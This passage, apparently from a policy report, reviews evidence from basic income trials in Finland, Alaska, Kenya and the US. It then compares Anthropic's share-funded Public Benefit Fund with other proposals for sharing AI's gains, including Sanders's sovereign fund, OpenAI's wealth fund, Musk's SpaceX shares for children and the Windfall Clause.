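In the second year the gap was 6.6 days, but the government had tightened the rules for unemployment benefits that January. The change affected the two groups differently, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the basic income.

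*Results of the basic income experiment* (Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, 2020) also reported that recipients were more satisfied with life and less depressed and lonely. That evidence is weaker because only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the phone survey, and happier people may have been more likely to respond.

Contrary to two popular predictions, recipients didn't stop working when officials stopped checking on them, or rush into jobs when work paid better. Many had been unemployed for a long time, and a third had only a basic education, so the main obstacle may have been that employers didn't want to hire them. A laid-off bookkeeper has more to offer an employer, unless AI has replaced other bookkeepers too.

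### Alaska: forty years of payments from an investment fund

The Alaska Permanent Fund is the closest precedent for how Anthropic's Fund might pay people. The state invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023) puts the dividend at around $2,000 a person, or $3,900 for an average household.

Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so there is no group of Alaskans without it to use as a comparison. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) instead compared Alaska with a combination of other states chosen to resemble it before payments began in 1982. They found no effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

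They suggest that two effects cancelled out. Some people may have worked less because they had more money, but residents also spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell to the rest of the world, which is consistent with this explanation. Other researchers have found small reductions in work in Alaska.

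Alaska's experience may make Anthropic's Fund look better than it is. University of Chicago News' *Universal Basic Income Policies Don't Cause People to Leave Workforce, Study Finds* (2018) describes the Alaskan dividend as a payout from a diversified portfolio, whereas Anthropic's Fund is known to own only Anthropic shares. Even so, Alaskan politicians, whom residents can vote out, have cut the dividend when the state needed money. The sharpest cut came in 2016, when the governor vetoed about half of it.

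### Does cash make people work less?

Two reviews from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about American cash pilots. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients*, from the Economic Security Project, a group that campaigns for guaranteed income, draws on more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, by Corinth and Mayhew of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, identifies 30 randomised pilots with published results on jobs. On average, cash raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest pilots it lowered the share by 3.2 points.

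The larger pilots deserve more weight. Half of the 30 paid 151 people or fewer, and in a group that small, a few people finding or losing jobs can change the result substantially. The estimates ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, which is too wide a spread to reflect the cash alone. The average pilot also lost 37% of its participants, and those who stay in touch may be doing better than those who don't. Even the biggest pilot, in Los Angeles, lost 55%. OpenResearch kept about 96%, so its result is the most reliable of the 30.

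Some of the Economic Security Project's most striking figures only compare recipients before and after a pilot. In Seattle, the share of recipients with jobs rose from 37% to 66% during the pilot. But American employers were hiring rapidly as the pandemic eased, and some of those people would have found work anyway.

The two camps also interpret the OpenResearch numbers differently. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal think tank, reports in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* that recipients in their twenties worked 1.84 hours less a week but spent 1.08 hours more on higher education. It reports no detectable effect on employment among those aged 30 and over. If that is right, much of the lost work was an investment in education. Vivalt and colleagues think the pattern is plausible but call it only suggestive, because they tested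 many subgroups and some will show an effect by chance. They found no significant increase in degrees.

Across all participants in the OpenResearch trial, Vivalt and colleagues found that the drop in hours worked came mostly from people leaving their main job, and they could rule out even a small average increase in time spent on childcare. The Economic Security Project argues that people who cut their hours often give up a second job to spend time with their children. It cites single parents in the trial, for whom this may be true.

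The best American evidence suggests that regular cash modestly reduces work. About four people in a hundred left or stayed out of a job because of the money, which is hard to reconcile with either the claim that cash strengthens employment or the fear that people will stop working. Whether the reduction is a drawback depends partly on how one values free time. Vivalt and colleagues note that recipients chose free time over the extra income, so they evidently valued it.

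Results for children have been disappointing too. The Star Tribune's *Does extra pay help poor families?* reports on Baby's First Years, a trial that gave low-income American mothers $333 a month. After four years, their children scored no better on language or behaviour. The president of the American Enterprise Institute took this as proof that money alone doesn't improve children's lives. A spokeswoman for the mayor of St. Paul, whose city ran its own pilots, replied that such programmes aren't meant to solve poverty by themselves. That is fair, though advocates had often hoped for more.

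### What the trials can't show

If one family in a town gets an extra $1,000 a month, its landlord has no particular reason to raise the rent. If every family gets it, landlords may raise rents across the town and end up with some of the money. A trial that scatters its recipients across two states can't detect this. Equitable Growth's *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?* makes a similar point about using targeted programmes to predict how a universal one would affect jobs.

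The Kenyan trial gives better evidence about the local economy because it paid whole villages. Prices in nearby markets didn't rise measurably, though the estimates are too rough to exclude a meaningful increase. Wages for farm and construction work rose, which helped labourers and hurt those who hired them. Land values also rose. In both Kenya and Alaska, much of the money came from outside the local economy. A national basic income funded by taxes would reduce some residents' spending while increasing others', so it would probably boost local business less. If the Fund paid one county, much of the money would again come from outside, because the Fund would raise it from investors all over the world.

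A three-year trial also can't show how people would treat a payment for life. Few people would quit a career for three years of $1,000 a month, but some might for forty. A short trial could also exaggerate the effect on work, because people may take time off while the money lasts and go back to work later. The OpenResearch results are consistent with both possibilities. The reduction in work grew over the trial, then seemed to shrink near the end, when recipients were looking harder for jobs. Alaska's payments are permanent but small, and Kenya's are long-term but go to people whose alternatives are very different from an American's. No trial has tested a large, permanent and universal payment in a rich country.

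All of this evidence also comes from economies in which employers still needed people. If AI made jobs scarce, someone else would be eager to replace a person who quit, so a basic income might reduce total employment less than the trials suggest. But recipients might also need the money for much longer and have less chance of earning more on top of it. A trial that raised a working household's income by 40% is weak evidence about the effects of replacing a whole salary, or of losing the status and routine that a career provides.

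### What could the Fund learn from this?

The Kenyan results suggest that, in poor countries, a lump sum is better for starting businesses and monthly payments are better for security. Recipients may be the best judges of which they need. Banerjee and colleagues mention an earlier GiveDirectly programme that let people choose, and the great majority preferred the lump sum.

Monthly payments would help an American who has just lost a job keep up with rent. A lump sum would suit someone who wanted to move to another city or pay for a training course. Once paid, it also wouldn't be affected by later changes in Anthropic's share price or its board's plans.

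The promise of future payments mattered in Kenya before the money arrived. If Anthropic's board could stop a 12-year scheme at any time, recipients would be sensible to treat it as a short one and might not invest. The Fund could avoid this by putting the full cost in an independent trust at the start. It could afford $3 billion a year at the offering valuation, and one year's budget would secure $1,000 a month for three years for about 83,000 people.

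The choice between targeted and universal payments is harder. The Finnish result suggests that letting long-term unemployed people keep the money after they find work does little to get them into jobs, so a fund that aims to raise employment could stop paying people once they find work and help someone else. But Verho and colleagues point out that other programmes that rewarded work, including a Canadian experiment in the 1990s, had larger effects. Paying everyone in a place might also support local businesses, as it seems to have done in Kenya and Alaska.

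Universal payments could also cause some Americans to lose other benefits, because their income would rise. OpenResearch mostly avoided this problem by leaving people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing out of its trial, and Illinois passed a law to protect participants' food assistance and some other benefits. If the Fund paid every adult in a county, it couldn't leave those people out, and without similar protection some of the poorest might end up worse off.

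Anthropic could itself fill some of the gaps in the evidence. Huamani reported in June that its $200 million research commitment is meant to support trials and "program evaluation". The Fund could choose ten small towns at random from a list of twenty and pay every adult in them $1,000 a month, then compare rents, wages and employment with those in the other ten. If each town had 5,000 adults, the payments would cost $600 million a year, a fifth of the Fund's possible budget.

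## How does the Fund compare with other plans for sharing the gains from AI?

Four months before it announced the Fund, Anthropic published its ideas for sharing the gains from AI, and nearly all of them depended on governments. Politicians and other AI companies also have plans. Most would share more money than the Fund could, or reach more people, but few have funding yet.

### What Anthropic asked governments to do

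Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, treats basic income as a last resort. He wants governments to first measure how AI affects jobs, then spend money to slow job losses, for example on wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. Long-term income support, possibly including a basic income, would come only if AI "permanently drives down the demand for labor". Taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) might fund the payments, but Amodei doesn't suggest tax rates or a payment amount.

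Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework alongside the essay, with proposals for three levels of US unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
| --- | --- |
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for employers who keep and retrain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out, possibly rules to slow the replacement of workers |
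| Above any historical peak | New taxes, with basic income, public funds of AI investments and worker ownership of AI companies as candidates for sharing the money |

Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the worst case. Its formal position is therefore that the country might need a basic income if unemployment passed the level of the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers had no job. The unemployment rate could also fail to show the problem, because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Anthropic accepts this and wants governments to track wages and the size of the workforce too.

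The framework argues for new taxes on the grounds that the United States taxes wages more heavily than investment income. If AI moves income from workers to owners, the government will collect a smaller share of the economy just as more people need help. Anthropic's options include a tax on consumption and a tax on AI use, measured by revenue, computing power or tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Anthropic said it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but did not say how much that would be.

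The Fund has no unemployment trigger, so its board could start paying people at 5% unemployment or refuse to at 25%. It also doesn't need a law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, offered to help fund the responses it recommended, "including those that are not traditionally financed by private firms". In hindsight, that looks like a hint of the Fund. But the summary also warned that voluntary action is no substitute for a government response that holds companies to the same standard. The warning was about employers retraining staff instead of laying them off, but it applies at least as well to gifts of shares, because one company's gift doesn't oblige its competitors to give anything.

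The $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund has a similar name, but it pays for outside research and has no announced holding of Anthropic shares. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, enough for about 7 to 40 projects. Researchers can apply to test long-lasting unconditional payments "at livable levels", or to compare taxes that might pay for them. But paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month for ten years would cost $120 million, or 60% of the research fund. About two weeks of the Public Benefit Fund's possible $3 billion a year would cover that.

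### A national fund of AI shares

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own half of the country's largest AI companies. He introduced a bill on 18 June to create a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents the fund as a way to give the public both money and control over AI.

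The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and pay out 5% a year to Americans. If the fund held $7 trillion, it would pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,020 for each resident. The total is more than a hundred times what Anthropic's Fund could spend, but only about a ninth of the gross cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month.

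Raising $350 billion a year would be difficult. Leading AI companies reinvest heavily and pay little or nothing in dividends, so the commissioners would have to sell shares. Every year, they would need to sell nearly four times as much stock as Anthropic sold to the public in the largest listing in history. Newsday reports that the bill would also give the public direct influence over corporate decisions, partly to stop AI from harming people. If that influence led companies to give up profitable products, the fund's $7 trillion in shares would lose value. Sanders might well accept less money in exchange for more control.

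Schena (2026) writes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that a government fund of AI stock would require many hard choices, including what counts as an AI company. Thomson Reuters reports that businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from everything else, with no shared directors or officers. Google would struggle to do that because its models run inside its search engine and email. A company that issued new shares, even to pay staff, would also have to give the government half of the added equity.

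The bill has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and Sanders will have to introduce it again. If it did become law, it would probably face a court challenge.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders in June and told him that he couldn't support 50% but wanted to work with him on the general idea, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had proposed its own "Public Wealth Fund" in April in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would invest in both AI developers and companies that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens.

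By July, OpenAI was discussing donating up to 5% of its shares to the federal government to start such a fund. The Free Press Journal reported that the two sides had not agreed on final terms, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the conversations as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes. According to The Financial Express, OpenAI hoped for a valuation of up to $1 trillion in a public listing. At that valuation, 5% would be worth $50 billion, or a single payment of $146 for each American.

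President Donald Trump has talked about government stakes in AI companies but hasn't published a plan. Fortune (2026) reports that in June he told reporters that AI companies might be "giving back something to the public", and that the public would become "very rich". He said he had discussed the idea with AI executives, but Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) found that his comments surprised some of the companies. The stakes would be voluntary, and Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that people had suggested 1% to 5%. Five per cent of even a $3 trillion company would be worth a one-time sum of less than $450 per American. Trump left open whether people would receive a dividend or the government would keep the money.

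Public ownership would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes. This incentive conflicts with another proposal in Amodei's June essay, that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous models. A government that owned half of a company could lose billions by blocking its best product. Sanders expects ownership to have the opposite effect and help the public stop harmful decisions. Much would depend on who held office, but a dividend could also make voters less willing to support rules that cut AI profits, because those rules would reduce their payments.

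In June, Fortune (2026) raised an objection similar to Laidlaw's, calling a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". The criticism is fair if the government buys the shares with public money. But if OpenAI donated the shares and they became worthless, taxpayers would lose nothing unless the government felt obliged to rescue a company it partly owned.

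### A share for every child

Elon Musk's promise is the most definite of the rival plans for paying the public directly. In October he promised every American child one share in SpaceX, his rocket company, which also owns his AI business, xAI. On 25 November he and the company raised this to two shares. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, reports that SpaceX will create new shares for its half, while Musk will give shares he already owns. SpaceX plans to transfer its shares in December, and Musk plans to transfer his in June 2027, when the lock-up on his shares ends.

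The shares will go into Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025 as tax-favoured investment accounts for children. Two shares were worth about $255 at November's price, or nearly $18 billion across 70 million accounts. But the government opened more than 60 million of those automatically, and parents still have to claim them. SpaceX says its gift covers "currently active" accounts and hasn't said whether unclaimed ones count. If only the accounts that families had opened themselves qualified, the total would be under $2.6 billion.

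SpaceX's half will dilute its stockholders by about 0.5%, a tenth of the dilution from Anthropic's first contribution. Musk owns roughly 45% of SpaceX, so he bears nearly half of that cost as well as the cost of his own shares.

On Thanksgiving Day Musk also promised another share "to all kids in America every year", but he hasn't explained how this would work. It would be closer to a UBI than anything Anthropic has said about the Fund, because it would be regular, individual, unconditional and universal among children. However, it wouldn't be cash, and families generally can't sell donated shares for five years or until the child is nearly grown. A newborn who received one share a year for 18 years would have about $2,300 worth at November's price, which could help with a college bill but wouldn't replace a parent's lost salary.

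Anthropic's framework would build on the same accounts. It would extend them first to young adults and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, let people withdraw money for retraining or moving, and put shares of AI companies in them. Anthropic admits that such accounts grow too slowly to make up for job losses in the near term. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 invested at birth becomes about $3,400 by age 18.

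In June the accounts could hold only index funds, which own small pieces of many companies. Treasury rules issued in September opened them to gifts of stock, so the Fund could presumably give children Anthropic shares. Its whole holding would provide 12 shares for each of 70 million accounts, worth about $1,070 a child at the Fund's $75 billion valuation. The children would already have accounts, and Anthropic's board couldn't take the shares back. But childless workers would get nothing, and they are as likely as parents to lose a job to AI.

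### Earlier private commitments

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a larger stake than Anthropic's Fund. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. Later share sales will have reduced its percentage. Because the Foundation is a separate charity, OpenAI can't take back and cancel its shares, as Anthropic could with the Fund's.

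So far the OpenAI Foundation has shown more interest in institutions than in sending people money. Its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* describes plans to give workers more say over how employers use AI and to help governments deliver public programmes. Those plans could make a future basic income easier to run, but they don't commit the Foundation to paying for one.

An older proposal would have companies promise part of their profits instead of their shares. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggested that AI companies commit in advance to give away a rising percentage of any extremely large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. O'Keefe and his colleagues hoped companies would readily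 agree, because a company that thinks a windfall is unlikely gives up little by signing early.

World output is now around $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at a yearly profit of $120 billion, well above even Anthropic's current revenue. The table compares the schedule with what the Fund could spend at a 4% payout rate. It assumes that Anthropic is worth 25 times its yearly profit, that its board makes every permitted contribution, and that world output stays at $120 trillion.

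| Anthropic's yearly profit | Owed under the Windfall Clause | The Fund's possible spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |
| $510 billion | $3.9 billion | $70 billion |
| $13 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

The Fund would do better at all three levels, by a wide margin until Anthropic's profits rivalled the output of a large country. Its trigger also comes much earlier. The first 5% didn't depend on success, and the next contribution becomes possible when the share price has risen 50%, even if Anthropic is still making losses. A company can keep its profit low for years by spending everything on growth, as Amazon did, and the public would get nothing from a profit trigger during that time.

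But the Windfall Clause would oblige the company to pay cash. Anthropic's board can refuse every further contribution. If it did, the Fund's spending in the bottom row would fall by about four-fifths. No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | Source of the money | Owner | Who benefits | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Fund | New Anthropic shares | Anthropic | Not decided | Anthropic has transferred the shares; the Fund had paid nothing by late November |
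| Amodei's basic income | Taxes on companies or capital gains | Government | People who lose work for good, or everyone | Suggestion |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | Donated shares and other investments | A public fund | US citizens | Proposal; talks were preliminary in July |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI shares | A nonprofit | Causes it chooses | Already holds its shares |
| Sanders's fund | A 50% tax paid in shares | Federal government | All Americans | Bill, not law |
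| Trump's "partnership" | Voluntary stakes in AI companies | Federal government | Unclear | Talk, with no published plan |
| Musk's gift | SpaceX's new shares and Musk's own | Each child | Children with active Trump Accounts | Promise, with the first shares due in December |
| Windfall Clause | A share of very large profits | Left to each agreement | People everywhere | Academic proposal |

### Gifts, taxes or public ownership?

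A voluntary gift can be faster than a tax. Anthropic moved the shares within eight days of announcing the Fund, while a tax needs approval from both houses of Congress and usually the president. But a tax is harder to undo, because Congress would have to repeal it in public, whereas Anthropic's board could cancel the Fund's shares at a meeting.

If Anthropic is worth 25 times its yearly profit, the Fund would give the public about as much as an extra five-point tax on the company's profits. The Fund owns 5% of Anthropic and can spend 4% of that holding's value each year, which at that valuation equals 5% of the profit (0.05 × 0.04 × 25 = 0.05). The ordinary US corporate tax is 21%. On a profit of $60 billion, Anthropic would owe up to $12.6 billion a year in corporate tax, about four times the $3 billion the Fund could spend.

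The Fund compares better at the moment, because Anthropic doesn't have a $60 billion profit to tax. The Fund can sell shares at prices that reflect the profits investors expect, so it can raise money before the government could tax those profits. A higher capital gains tax could also raise money early, whenever investors sold shares that had gone up. Americans report roughly $1 trillion of capital gains in a typical year, so each extra percentage point might raise up to $10 billion a year, minus whatever people avoid by delaying sales.

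Taxes have a further advantage if Anthropic loses to its competitors. The Fund would then be worth little, while a tax on all AI companies would collect from whichever of them did well. If employers and their customers kept the savings from using AI, so that no AI company did well, Sanders's fund would also do poorly because it would own only AI businesses. OpenAI's wealth fund would still gain from its shares in the employers. A general tax on profits or consumption would raise money from almost anyone who benefited.

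Voters have the most say over a tax and no formal say over the Fund. They would have an indirect say over Sanders's commissioners, since elected politicians would choose them. Democratic control doesn't guarantee generous payments, and Alaska's governor cut the dividend paid to residents. Children's accounts need less democratic control, because nobody can redirect the shares once each child owns them.

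Money from a US tax or from Sanders's fund would also go only to Americans, so a call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to Claude would get none of it. Anthropic's Fund, the OpenAI Foundation and the Windfall Clause could pay people anywhere, and for workers abroad that may matter more than whether American voters control the money.

### Are such funds public relations?

Anthropic announced the Fund a month before its listing. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) noted that public reaction to AI was becoming more negative at the time. The company had an obvious interest in looking generous when the listing was drawing attention to its wealth.

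Critics also suspect that companies give shares to avoid taxes or regulation. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that OpenAI's offer is meant to ward off a backlash and win favour with the Trump administration. It also argues that 5% is a bad bargain, because the plan either rests on hype or is far too small to cover the damage AI could do. This is a strong objection to a fund meant to support a whole country, which Anthropic's Fund couldn't do even if the company grew several times larger.

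The insurance could be good value for stockholders. At the offering valuation, the Fund's 5% was worth $75 billion, while a tax like Sanders's would take $750 billion. The Fund would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such a tax by ten percentage points. Sanders's bill may have less than a ten per cent chance of passing, but the Fund might also discourage smaller taxes that are much more likely.

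Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that the AI leaders floating plans to share wealth know that politics could turn against the very rich. In January, Amodei told billionaires that it was in their interest to support well-designed taxes because an angry public would otherwise impose worse ones. His argument for taxes doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic wants a fund instead of them, and neither does the June framework, which names several taxes that Anthropic would have to pay.

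Supporting taxes in general commits Anthropic to little, though. It hasn't endorsed a rate or a bill, and it could praise redistribution in essays while lobbying against each tax that came before Congress. Nothing suggests that it has done so, but its response to the first serious bill will be better evidence of its intentions than the timing of the Fund.

One reply to the critics is that a binding gift is worth the same whatever the motive. A laid-off clerk can pay the rent with $12,000 from a company that wanted good publicity. This is true of money that has left the Fund, but the argument is less convincing for the shares still inside, because Anthropic can change its mind about those. If the company mainly wanted a better image before the listing, it has less reason to follow through now that it has listed.

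The Fund can also exist alongside taxes, since Anthropic still owes its ordinary taxes and Congress can still add new ones. But legislators may treat the gift as a reason not to. If they would never have passed a tax, the public gains whatever the Fund pays out. If they drop a ten-point tax on Anthropic's profits because of the Fund, the public loses about twice what it gains, and more if the tax would have covered the whole industry. Anthropic could largely answer this criticism by backing a specific tax that would cost it more than the Fund does.
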